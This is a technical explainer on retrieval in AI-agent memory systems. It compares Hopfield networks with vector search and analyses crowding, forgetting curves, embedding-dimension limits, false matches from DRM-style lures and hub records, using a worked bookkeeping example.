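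As the previous section noted, softmax in the limit of infinite sharpness agrees with a k = 1 search on embeddings of equal length. The two differ only when records tie for first place, because softmax splits a tie evenly at any sharpness, while the search has to pick one record.

Designers of neural memories moved in the opposite direction. According to Ramsauer and colleagues in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, early memory networks picked the pattern with the largest dot product, and later ones used softmax to make the step differentiable. A small change in the query usually doesn't change which pattern is picked, so the training algorithm gets no useful gradient. Softmax responds to every small change, but it returns a blend of the stored patterns.

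The limit also gives each record an exact basin, the set of queries that are closer to it than to any other record. In the bookkeeping example, a query is closer to A than to B (the second-signature rule for Marsh Stationery) whenever three times its third number is larger than its second. Thursday's request, (2, 2, 1), meets this condition because 3 is larger than 2. A slightly different wording with the embedding (2, 2, 0.6) does not, because 1.8 is smaller than 2, and a search with k = 1 returns B. The basins cover every possible query, so even the request to book lunch falls into A's basin, at a similarity of 0.44. A similarity threshold shrinks the basins and leaves gaps where the search returns nothing.

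A Hopfield network repeats its update until it settles, while a vector search takes a single step, though some agents search more than once. In the cloud mode of *SuperLocalMemory V3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a language model checks whether the results are sufficient, and if not, the system refines the query and searches again. A wrong first result could make the second query worse. Hopfield's proof that the network always settles does not cover this loop, because the loop has no energy function that falls at every step.

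### Where blends can still arise

A memory can store items separately and still return blends of them. The modern Hopfield network can do this even though, as Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025) describe it, each item has its own unit. *Relating Hopfield Networks to Episodic Control* finds that the differentiable neural dictionary, a key-value memory from reinforcement learning, is mathematically close to a Hopfield network. The dictionary returns a weighted mix of the values attached to the k nearest keys. A mix makes sense if the values are numbers, such as estimates of future reward, but the words "euros" and "pounds" have no useful average.

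Agents that store text can create blends when they write to memory. According to its project page (SuperLocalMemory, 2026), SuperLocalMemory can cluster related facts into consolidated summaries. Suppose such a feature merged A and B into "Supplier invoices are in euros and need a second signature", a rule the owner never gave. That summary is the written equivalent of a mixture state, and exact search would return it as reliably as any other record.

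The merged record might even outrank the originals. If its embedding lay halfway between those of A and B, its similarity to Thursday's request would be 0.98, compared with 0.89 for A, because the request itself lies between the two. (The embedding model computes a fresh embedding for the summary, which need not lie exactly halfway.)

SuperLocalMemory V3.3 can also turn repeated patterns into short instructions, which it adds to the prompt at the start of each session. Bhardwaj requires at least five observations of a pattern and a confidence of at least 0.7:

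$$\text{confidence} = \min\left(\frac{n}{10},\, 1\right) \times 2\,|r - 0.5|$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $r$ is the rate at which the pattern held. Five observations cap the confidence at 0.5, which is too low, so the effective minimum is seven. With ten or more, a rate of 85% is enough. If 17 of the last 20 supplier invoices were in euros, the agent could start every session with a rule about euros that doesn't mention the three exceptions.

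This may not have misled anyone yet. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* that the system's learning layer, which includes these instructions, had not altered the agent's behaviour in their own stores. They also describe MemFail, a benchmark that treats summarisation, storage and retrieval as separate operations and traces each wrong answer to one of them. Without such a test, it is easy to mistake a bad summary for a bad search.

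The model can also blend records as it reads them, for instance by applying Marsh Stationery's signature rule to Harlow Print. Its attention layers compute softmax mixes of word representations, not of whole records. The theory of metastable states therefore cannot predict how often a model will confuse two records, and experiments on models are needed to find out.

### SuperLocalMemory's Hopfield channel

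One agent memory, SuperLocalMemory, does use the softmax update for retrieval. Bhardwaj proposed this in the V3 paper, and V3.3 added it as one of seven search methods, or channels, whose ranked lists the software combines. The channel is meant to complete partial cues. A SuperLocalMemory page lists it as off by default, and version 4.0 still includes it.

V3.3 sets the sharpness to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, this is about 0.036. How the channel behaves at that value depends on the length of the stored vectors, which the V3.3 paper does not specify. V3 stores each embedding without rescaling it and computes a unit-length version separately. Nomic's example code for the embedding model scales vectors to unit length in a separate last step.

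A compression test in the V3.3 paper weakly suggests that its embeddings have a length of about 1. Storing them at 4 bits caused a mean squared error of 0.000016 per number, or about 0.012 over 768 numbers, and reduced cosine similarity by 0.006. A small error reduces cosine similarity by roughly half the squared error divided by the vector's squared length, and 0.006 is half of 0.012, so the squared length is about 1. However, the test may have rescaled the vectors first, and the Hopfield channel may use different vectors.

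If the channel does use vectors of length 1, it barely distinguishes between records. The dot product of the query with any record lies between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most $e^{2 \times 0.036}$, or about 1.075, times the smallest. The records that scored 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30 would get 33.6%, 33.6% and 32.9% of the weight. In a store of 1,000 records, a perfect match would get 0.104% of the weight if all the others were at right angles to the query, compared with 0.100% under an even split. For any query, the output lies within a distance of 0.075 of the plain average of all the stored vectors.

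The separation condition leads to the same conclusion. Two records can have separate attractors only if $\beta(1-c)$ is greater than 2, but here it is at most 0.072, even if the records point in opposite directions.

The setting makes more sense for longer vectors. If the numbers in an embedding are typically about 1 in size, its length is about $\sqrt{768}$, or 28. Dot products are then 768 times as large as for unit vectors, so the setting has the same effect as a sharpness of 28 on unit vectors. The three records would get 63.5%, 36.5% and practically nothing.

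How the software turns the output into a ranked list also matters, but Bhardwaj does not explain it. Ranking records by their softmax weights would give the same order as ranking them by dot product, so the low sharpness would do no harm, but the channel would add little to an ordinary search. Ranking them by closeness to the output would be worse because, with unit vectors, nearly every query would produce the same list, headed by the records closest to the average of the store.

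Such a list could affect the final results. Each channel gives a record a score of $w/(15 + \text{rank})$, where $w$ is 1.2 for the semantic channel and 0.8 for the Hopfield channel. The best semantic match gets 0.075 from the semantic channel. A record ranked tenth in that channel and first in the Hopfield channel gets 0.048 + 0.050 = 0.098. On these two channels alone, it overtakes the best semantic match unless that match ranks in the top 19 of the Hopfield list. A second model then reads each candidate alongside the query and may correct the order.

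The published results don't show whether any of this happens. V3.3 scored 70.4% on 304 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, while the earlier four-channel version scored 74.8% on a larger set. Bhardwaj attributes the drop to the difficulty of combining more channels, which hurt simple questions most, but did not test the Hopfield channel separately.

### Links between records

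Dury (2026) argues in *Predictive Associative Memory* that similarity search misses something basic about memory, because useful memories need not resemble the cue. Stairs can remind someone of a slip, even though the two do not look alike. Suppose the bookkeeping agent once paid a supplier twice after a bank import failed, and stored the failure and the double payment as separate records. When the import fails again, the agent needs the record of the double payment, but the text of that record does not mention imports.

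The objection applies to both sides of the analogy. As Dury points out, modern Hopfield networks complete individual patterns but store no structure between them. (An associative memory can store links if its keys and values differ, so that the key for one event returns the next event, but the standard Hopfield network uses the same patterns for both.)

Dury trained a network to predict which stored states had occurred close together in time. On a synthetic benchmark, the network's top result was a true associate 97% of the time. Its first 20 results included 42% of the associates that lay across a boundary in the data, while cosine similarity found none of them. Shuffling the order of events cut that share by 90%, which is good evidence that the network had learned from timing. However, it recalled associations only from situations it had already experienced, which is a serious limitation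 for an agent whose users rarely phrase a request the same way twice.

*Adaptive Hopfield Network* (2025) describes a memory that still retrieves by similarity but learns the similarity measure from examples, and it proves that retrieval is optimal for noisy, masked and biased cues. This should help when the cue is a damaged version of the right record, but it would not connect a failed import to a double payment, because neither is a damaged version of the other.

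Some agent memories add links outside the similarity search. When SuperLocalMemory V3 finds a matching record, it also retrieves every other fact from the same "scene". This could recover the double payment, but it could also bring in facts unrelated to the request, and a similarity threshold on the original search would not exclude them.

### What carries over

The table applies to a plain vector store that returns whole records.

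| Idea from the theory | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | By analogy | Competitors can crowd out the right record as the store grows, but formulas such as 0.138N do not apply, and there is no load at which shared weights make all records fail together. |
| Interference through shared weights | Not at all | Adding a record leaves every other embedding and text unchanged. |
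| Interference from competitors | By analogy | A closer record can take the place of the right one, but many weak matches cannot add up to outweigh a strong one. |
| Basins | Exactly, for k = 1 and embeddings of equal length | Each record's basin is the set of queries closest to it, as in the softmax memory at unlimited sharpness. |
| Spurious attractors | Not at all | The search returns only stored records, although a stored record may itself be a faulty summary. |

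## Does retrieval get worse as the memory fills?

Retrieval usually gets worse as a memory fills, because each new record may be closer to the query than the correct one. This effect, called crowding, depends more on how many records resemble each other than on the total number stored.

A second limit is the embeddings' fixed number of dimensions. Because of it, some groups of records may never appear together as the top results, whatever the query. But recent work suggests that this limit explains few of the failures researchers have measured.

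### False matches in a growing index

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, gave an early account of crowding. Suppose a store holds $n$ records, one of them right, and each of the others has a probability $p$ of scoring higher than the right one. If the records are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{n-1}$$

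If $p$ is one in a million, the chance is 1% in a store of 10,000 records and 63% in a store of a million.

The value of $p$ depends on the number of dimensions. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere, $p$ would be the share of the surface that lies closer to the query than the right record. If the right record has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query, that share is 25% in 3 dimensions, 2% in 16 and about 0.001% in 64. Extra dimensions should therefore protect a store very well, provided the embeddings are spread across them.

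To test this, Reimers and Gurevych trained embedding models on questions from the Bing search engine and searched increasingly large collections of web passages. They compared the models with BM25, a standard keyword search that scores passages by the words they share with the query. The score below is 100 if the right passage always comes first. The right passage earns half the points in second place, a third in third place, and nothing below tenth place.

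| Search method | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Embeddings, 128 dimensions | 90.3 | 77.9 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| Embeddings, 768 dimensions | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

Keyword search also got worse, so embeddings are not the only cause. Using six times as many embedding dimensions improved results by less than two points at any collection size. Some of the decline is an artefact of the scoring, because most questions have only one passage marked as right, and a larger collection contains other good answers that are counted as mistakes.

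A second experiment avoided that problem by filling the index with strings of random letters. The 768-dimension model ranked a random string above the right passage for 2.1% of questions when the index held 100,000 strings and for 7.0% when it held 100 million, while BM25 never did.

These error rates are far higher than they would be for evenly spread embeddings, so Reimers and Gurevych conclude that the models use only a small part of the available space. The errors also grew far more slowly than the formula implies. If every question had been equally prone to error, an error rate of 2.1% at 100,000 strings would have become 19% at a million, but the measured rate was 3.3%. Random strings were probably a serious risk for only a few questions and little risk for the rest.

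### Forgetting curves without real forgetting

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, applied the idea to memory. They stored 1,000 facts spread over 30 simulated days, queried the store on day 30 and counted how often the right fact came first. They fitted a curve in which the share of facts recalled at age $t$ is proportional to $t^{-b}$, where the forgetting exponent $b$ measures how steeply recall falls with age.

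Barman and colleagues report a forgetting exponent of about 0.009 when there are no distractors, so a fact ten times as old is only 2% less likely to be retrieved. With 10,000 distractors, the exponent rises to 0.460, and a fact ten times as old is 65% less likely to be retrieved. Studies of human memory typically find an exponent near 0.5. Barman and colleagues conclude that competition, rather than the passage of time alone, causes the forgetting.

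That contrast may combine results from two set-ups. In separate runs with embeddings cut to 64 dimensions, the exponent also started at 0.009, but 10,000 competitors from the same Wikipedia articles as the targets raised it only to 0.105, and 40,000 raised it to 0.161. The paper also acknowledges that the 0.460 comes from a tuned region of the settings.

The same series shows how strongly dimension matters. With 40,000 competitors from the same articles, the embedding model BGE-large gave these results:

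| Dimensions kept | Targets still ranked first |
|---|---|
| 64 | 81.4% |
| 128 | 97.8% |
| 256 | 99.5% |
| 1,024 (all) | 99.8% |

At full size, then, the store forgot almost nothing. Barman and colleagues nevertheless expect real systems to be vulnerable, because they find that embeddings vary in far fewer directions than their nominal length suggests. They measure this effective dimension with the participation ratio:

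$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

Each $\lambda$ is the variance of the embeddings along one of a set of perpendicular directions. With four directions, the ratio is 4 if their variances are equal, and about 1.06 if one direction accounts for 97% of the variance and the others for 1% each. For three models with 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions, the measured ratios were 15.7, 16.6 and 16.3.

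An effective dimension of 16 cannot explain the results, however. The smallest of those models, MiniLM, ranked only 27% of the targets first with no added competitors, and none with 4,000. BGE-large has practically the same effective dimension but still ranked 99.8% of the targets first with 40,000 added competitors.

The figure of 16 is doubtful. *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, gives BGE-large a participation ratio of 158. It explains that the earlier measurement used embeddings already projected onto fewer dimensions, which removes the many directions that each hold a little variance. The team now prefers a local estimate of 10.6, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of 10.6 dimensions, doubling the radius of a neighbourhood multiplies the number of records inside it by about 1,550.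 A local estimate measures crowding better, since records compete with their neighbours, but it does not change the near-perfect result at full size.

### A formula for retention

*The Price of Meaning* also derives a formula for how long a record stays retrievable. Around each query is a region in which any other record would outrank the right one. Let $\mu$, the mass of the region, be the probability that a new record falls inside it, and let $\Lambda$ be the expected number of new records. The probability that the right record still comes first is

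$$R = e^{-\mu\Lambda}$$

The reasoning is similar to Reimers and Gurevych's. Each new record misses the region with probability $1-\mu$, so all $n$ miss it with probability $(1-\mu)^n$, which is nearly $e^{-\mu n}$ when $\mu$ is small.

The derivation assumes that the store ranks records by a measure such as cosine similarity, and that every neighbourhood contains some probability mass, however small. It also assumes that new records arrive independently, each with the same chance of landing in a given neighbourhood, that records are never removed, and that a single closer record counts as a complete loss. Under these assumptions, retention falls to zero if records keep arriving forever, but this could take a very long time. With a mass of one in a billion, retention would still be 99.9% after a million new records. Barman and colleagues note that their theorem proves that forgetting occurs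 but does not determine how much.

Suppose the mass is 0.0001. Then 1,000 competitors leave 90% retention and 10,000 leave 37%. These figures are for a search that returns one record. If the search returns five, the right record is lost only when at least five competitors land in the region. Their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean $m = \mu\Lambda$, so the probability of keeping the right record is

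$$e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{m^3}{6} + \frac{m^4}{24}\right)$$

| Competitors added | Expected number in the region | Kept with k = 1 | Kept with k = 5 | Kept with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 14% | 95% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 44% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3% | 46% |

Retention falls to 37% at about 54,000 competitors when the search returns five results, compared with 10,000 when it returns one. The decline is also more sudden with five. However, when the right record is returned, the model still has to choose between it and several competitors.

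Similar notes can crowd an agent's memory while it is still small. Suppose the bookkeeping agent writes a note after each weekly payment to Harlow Print, and each note has a 5% chance of outranking the note about euros when the next invoice arrives. After a year, the expected number of notes that outrank it is 0.05 × 52 = 2.6. The euro note comes first only 7% of the time, although it is in the top five 88% of the time. Ten thousand notes about office furniture might do less harm than those 52 payment notes. Crowding can also keep planted records out of the top results.

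Average retention across many records falls more slowly than the formula predicts for a record of average mass. Suppose half of the records have a mass of 0.001 and the rest 0.00001. After 10,000 arrivals, almost all of the records with the larger mass are lost, but the others still have 90% retention, so average retention is 45%. If every record had the average mass, it would be below 1%. This would explain why random strings did so little extra damage as their number grew. Barman and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to derive a power law for the whole store from an exponential curve for each record.

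### Five kinds of memory

The second paper, which also tests false recall, compares five memory designs.

| Memory | How it finds a fact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vector store | Cosine similarity | Forgetting exponent of 0.440 with 10,000 competitors |
| Graph | Links between similar records | Forgetting exponent of 0.478 with 10,000 competitors |
| Prompt | A language model reads every fact | Near-perfect recall below about 100 competitors, almost none above 200 |
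| Model weights | A language model answers from its training | 100% accuracy on facts with fewer than 50 similar sentences in a Wikipedia sample, 11% on those with more than 1,000 |
| Keyword search | BM25, then a language model rates the results | No forgetting |

The two designs that rely on a language model's own recall used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, so the collapse at 200 competitors is a poor guide to how today's models handle a long prompt. The result for the weights comes from comparing different questions, and those about crowded topics may have been harder for reasons other than crowding.

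Keyword search showed no forgetting, but its results agreed with those of semantic search on only 15.5% of queries. Barman and colleagues see this as a trade-off, since a search that ignores meaning avoids forgetting but cannot generalise. However, agreement with semantic search does not measure usefulness, because keyword search may have returned the correct result when the two disagree.

Some kinds of crowding also affect keyword search. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) finds that keyword search is particularly sensitive to repeated words and to records that give conflicting values for the same detail, while embedding search is vulnerable to crowding by related meanings. Fifty notes containing "Harlow Print", "invoice" and "pay" would cause problems for both methods.

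### How much of the forgetting comes from the set-up?

The forgetting experiments made old records harder to find in two ways that a plain vector store does not. The first was to multiply each record's similarity by a factor that shrinks with age. With the settings in *The Price of Meaning*, a record keeps 91% of its score after one day and 38% after 30. A day-old record with a cosine similarity of 0.45 would beat a perfect match from a month earlier. The experiments are a fair warning to designers who favour recent records this strongly, but cosine similarity alone ignores age.

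The experiments also added random noise to the query, and the noise grew with the age of the target record. For an embedding of length 1, the noise after 30 days has a length of about 0.8 in the interference runs of *The Geometry of Forgetting* and about 2.7 in the later paper. With the later paper's noise, the query's cosine similarity to its target record is only about 0.34. Some mismatch is realistic, because users do not repeat their notes word for word, but a vector store does not increase that mismatch as a record ages.

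These settings seem to matter more than the embedding model. For BGE-large at its full 1,024 dimensions, the exponent is 0.002 with 40,000 competitors in the first paper, 0.440 with 10,000 in the second, and 0.831 with 5,000 in a further test. Barman and colleagues chose the rate of the age penalty to match the earlier value of 0.460, so the 0.440 does not independently confirm it.

Their test of longer embeddings also suggests that the noise causes much of the effect. They appended zeros to each embedding, which leaves every cosine similarity between records unchanged, yet the exponent fell from 0.831 to 0.308 as the length grew from 1,024 to 4,096. This is probably because the noise was spread over all 4,096 numbers, so three quarters of its variance fell where the records held only zeros and could not affect the ranking.

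All five authors work at the company Sentra, and one is also at MIT. All five also declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs, whose name is on the code repositories. These ties are not a reason to dismiss the results, and the authors disclose most of the weaknesses described here. But their broad conclusion, that every memory organised by meaning must forget and that scale alone will not help, needs support from groups with no stake in it.

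Counting only the first result also makes forgetting look worse than it is, because most agents retrieve several records. *Memanto* (2026), which describes an agent memory system, reports that raising the number of retrieved records from 10 to 100 improved the system's score by 28.4 percentage points on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. Better prompts added only 2.2 points. A capable language model can often pick the right record out of a long list, so an agent may still be able to use a record ranked twentieth.

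Tests of whole agents show a decline over time, but they cannot isolate the effect of crowding. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) compared one-week histories with three-month histories. In one comparison, 11 of 14 language models and memory agents did worse on the longer histories, and the score of an agent called MemoBase fell from 68.9 to 45.6. The longer histories also contained more facts that had changed or become invalid, so an agent could find the record it searched for and still fail because it did not notice that the record was out of date.

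### Groups of records that no query can return

Even without crowding, the search may be unable to return the right group of records. For example, suppose three records are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, each query is a point on that line, and the search returns the two nearest records. No query can return records 1 and 3 together, because record 2 is always closer than one of them. In two dimensions, moving record 2 off the line lets a query return that pair.

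Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, extend this to any number of records and dimensions. They ask how many dimensions $d$ a store of $n$ records needs for every possible group of $k$ records to be the top $k$ results for some query. All embeddings have length 1, and each record in the group must outscore every record outside it by at least $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin.

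The proof shows that queries for different groups must be some minimum distance apart. For any two different groups, let $i$ be a record that is only in the first and $j$ a record that is only in the second. The first group's query scores $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and the second group's query scores $j$ above $i$ by at least $2\gamma$. Since the embeddings of $i$ and $j$ are at most 2 apart, the two queries must be at least $2\gamma$ apart.

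One can therefore draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query without any two overlapping. All these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$, so the larger ball has room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ of them. There has to be one for each group, which gives

$$\binom{n}{k} \leq \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad d \geq \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

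For a margin of 0.1, an agent that retrieves 10 records from a store of 10,000 needs embeddings with at least 33 dimensions. With a million records, the minimum is 52. Most embedding models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, far more than the minimum at the scale of an agent's memory. The minimum becomes high only for very large groups. Retrieving groups of 1,000 from a store of a million requires at least 3,296 dimensions.

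That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because no embedding could achieve a margin of 0.1 for groups of 1,000. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible margin for groups of $k$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, even with unlimited dimensions. For groups of 1,000, that is about 0.016. The paper also proves that, in a store of $n$ records, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \ln(n/k)$ is both necessary and sufficient to get close to the best margin. For groups of 10, growing the store from 10,000 records to a million raises the required number of dimensions by only about two thirds.

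Without a margin, roughly $2k$ dimensions are enough for a store of any size, as Weller and colleagues acknowledge. But the construction that achieves this generally needs numbers of unlimited precision, and even a tiny error could change the results.

### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to see whether real models run into trouble. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. The right answers all come from the same 46 people, paired in almost every possible way. A smaller version contains only those 46. The scores show what share of the right records each search found:

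| Search method | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, many vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The queries are easy to answer by reading the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 correctly when it received the 46 descriptions in its prompt. Keyword search did well because queries and descriptions used the same words. When the researchers replaced the things people liked with synonyms, keyword search's score on the small version fell by nearly 90%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 39%.

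Embeddings with fewer dimensions did worse, which fits the theory, but a lack of dimensions cannot be the main reason for the failures. Models with 4,096 dimensions still failed, even though 12 dimensions were enough to represent every pair among 46 records when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether better query embeddings alone could improve retrieval. They kept the record embeddings fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible embedding of each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, such an embedding could retrieve at least 95% of the right records. The main exception was a dataset in which a typical query has 529 right answers, and the theory predicts trouble with groups that large. Actual models rarely retrieved more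 than half of the right records and often retrieved less than a quarter.

Training did not close the gap. A version of Qwen3 Embedding fine-tuned on LIMIT answered all its training queries correctly but found only 6.8% of the right records for new queries, although it had seen all 46 people during training. A fine-tuned model with many vectors per text found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training method might do better, but their results suggest that the right records could usually be retrieved if the model did not place the query at the wrong point in the embedding space. Deleting old records would not correct the query's position.

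Some tasks seem to need more than one vector per text. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of ranking tasks where a single vector must grow exponentially in size, while a set of vectors of moderate total size is enough.

### What more dimensions buy

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, trained 13 models of different sizes, each with a range of embedding lengths. They measured how well each model separated a right passage from 256 random ones, with lower values being better. For a given model, the error followed a power law in the number of dimensions $D$:

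$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the error that remains however long the embeddings are. For a mid-sized model with 41 million parameters, the fitted curve gives an error of 1.28 at 32 dimensions, 0.38 at 256, 0.35 at 1,024 and 0.34 at 4,096. Nearly all the benefit comes before 256 dimensions, and the other models in its family show a similar pattern. A better model helped more than longer embeddings. A 29-million-parameter model with embeddings of about 8,000 dimensions did worse than the 41-million-parameter model with 256.

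Random passages are easy to distinguish from the right one, so these curves probably understate the value of extra dimensions in a store full of similar notes. The gains were also less reliable on material unlike the training data. Several models got worse at finding scientific papers from a description as their embeddings grew longer. An agent's notes on suppliers and invoices are also unlike the web searches these models were trained on, so it makes sense to test longer embeddings on the agent's own records before adopting them.

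## When does an irrelevant memory get retrieved, and what does the agent do with it?

An agent retrieves an irrelevant record when the record's similarity to the query passes the threshold, and such a false match is more likely in a larger store. Suppose each record has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match with a given query. By the formula in the previous section, the chance of at least one false match per query is about 10% in a store of 10,000 records and 63% in a store of 100,000. An agent with 10,000 records that searches its memory 20 times a day should expect about two false matches a day. To reduce the chance to 1% per query, that agent would need a false-match rate of about 1 in a million per record.

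The formula assumes that records match independently, but an agent's notes do not. Fifty notes about payments to Harlow Print will mostly match or miss a query together. If the 10,000 records were really 1,000 groups of ten near-copies, the chance of a query returning any false match would drop from 10% to 1%, but when it did, it would return ten irrelevant records at once. The average number of false matches per query would still be 0.1.

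Risk also varies between queries, as the experiment with random letters suggested. Suppose only one query in ten is at risk, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per record. In a store of 100,000 records, the overall rate is then 10% instead of 63%. The formula is therefore better for seeing how the risk grows than for predicting its size.

### The word-list test

Psychologists can reliably produce false memories with the DRM test, named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. People study a list of words such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, and many of them later remember "sleep", which was not on the list. People accept about 55% of these unlisted words, called lures.

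In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman and colleagues ran the test on BGE-large. They embedded 24 published lists, each with 15 studied words and one lure. A word counted as remembered if its similarity to the list exceeded a threshold, which they set so that no unrelated word did. Of the 24 lures, 14 (58.3%) counted as remembered.

Barman and colleagues emphasize how close this result is to the human figure. But with 24 lists, a single lure changes the result by 4.2 percentage points, more than the gap between the two figures. A standard 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 24 runs from about 39% to 76%. The result also depends on the model. In their second paper, *The Price of Meaning*, the smaller MiniLM accepted only 5 of the 24 lures.

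The test does not translate directly to an agent, because a vector store cannot return "sleep" if nobody stored it. The closest equivalent is a query about something the agent has never dealt with. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has notes on the currencies of fifteen suppliers, and the owner asks about a sixteenth. Notes on the other fifteen may well pass the threshold, and if the software treats a match as proof that the answer is in memory, it will be wrong.

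A model that reads the records can reject lures. Barman and colleagues put each word list into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B and asked whether the lure was on it. The model accepted no lures, presumably because it could check the words themselves. Keyword search also accepted none.

Barman and colleagues expect production systems to accept related but wrong matches about as often as right ones, which seems too strong. Psychologists built these lists to produce exactly this error by choosing words that are all associated with the lure, and an agent's notes rarely follow that pattern. The test also used single words with a model designed for sentences. It does show that a threshold strict enough to exclude everything unrelated can still admit a lot that is merely related.

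### Can a stricter threshold keep the lures out?

*The Price of Meaning* contains a proof that sometimes it can't. Let the score of an item with embedding $x$ be $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ stands for the query and has length 1. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the studied items, and suppose that each beats the threshold $\tau$ by at least a margin $m$. Finally, suppose that the lure $c$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of some weighted average of the studied items, with weights $a_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

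$$f(c) \;\geq\; \sum_i a_i f(x_i) - \delta \;\geq\; \tau + m - \delta$$

The first step works because the score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores. The lure may differ from that average by a vector of length $\delta$, which can lower its score by at most $\delta$. The second step works because an average of numbers that are all at least $\tau + m$ is also at least $\tau + m$. If $\delta$ is smaller than $m$, the lure passes the threshold. If $\delta$ is zero, any threshold that accepts all the studied items also accepts the lure. For example, a lure halfway between records that score 0.86 and 0.90 scores 0.88, and any threshold high enough to exclude it also excludes the record that scores 0.86.

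The proof applies only if every studied item passes the threshold, so a designer who is willing to lose a few correct records can still raise the threshold and keep the lure out. If embeddings have length 1, as they do in most similarity searches, $\delta$ cannot be zero unless the lure has the same embedding as a studied item, because an average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. In that case, $\delta$ is at least 1 minus the lure's similarity to the nearest studied item. If that similarity is 0.9, then $\delta$ is at least 0.1, and at the paper's threshold of 0.864, every studied word would have to score above 0.964 for the proof to apply.

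The theorem's mathematics is sound, but the experiment by Barman and colleagues does not confirm its premise. They report that $\delta$ was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures, and they take this as confirmation. If that were true at a threshold of 0.864, all 24 lures would have passed, but only 14 did. The theorem's conditions must therefore fail for at least 10 of the lists at that threshold, and for at least 19 with MiniLM. They may have measured the margin at a different threshold.

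*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), on the poisoning of stored answers, reaches most of the same conclusion with a simpler argument that uses no averages. It compares a query that a record should match with one that it should not. If the wrong query is at least as similar to the record as the right one, every threshold that admits the right query also admits the wrong one. A single such pair is enough to show that no threshold can separate all right queries from wrong ones. Such pairs are easy to find because adding one condition to a query can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

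The two papers also report different thresholds, 0.82 in the first and 0.864 in the second, despite using the same model and the same rule for choosing the threshold and reporting the same 58.3%. Neither explains the difference. If the scores were the same in both papers, both thresholds could give 58.3% only if no lure scored between them. Both papers also describe trying thresholds in steps of 0.01, which would have skipped 0.864, and the second paper gives 0.82 as the threshold for MiniLM. The preparation of the words may have changed between the papers, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. Either way, the two reports of 58.3% should count as one result, and neither threshold is a safe default for a product.

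### Records that turn up everywhere

Hubs, the records retrieved for unusually many queries, can appear without anyone planning them. Miloš Radovanović and colleagues described the effect in 2010 and linked it to high-dimensional data. For example, if a store holds 4 records and returns 2 for each of 6 queries, it makes 12 retrievals, an average of 3 per record. A hub would be retrieved more often than that average.

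Suppose three of the records have the invented embeddings below, each pointing in a different direction, and the fourth points between them. The six queries are (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1), (1, 1, 3), (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2).

| Record | Embedding | Times ranked first | Times in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on payments | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Note on staff | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Note on equipment | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
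| Diary of the office move | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 6 |

The query (3, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.90 to the note on payments and 0.87 to the diary. For the query (2, 1, 1), the diary scores higher, at 0.94 against 0.82. Every top-2 search returns the diary because it is fairly close to every query, even though each query is weighted towards the topic of one of the other notes.

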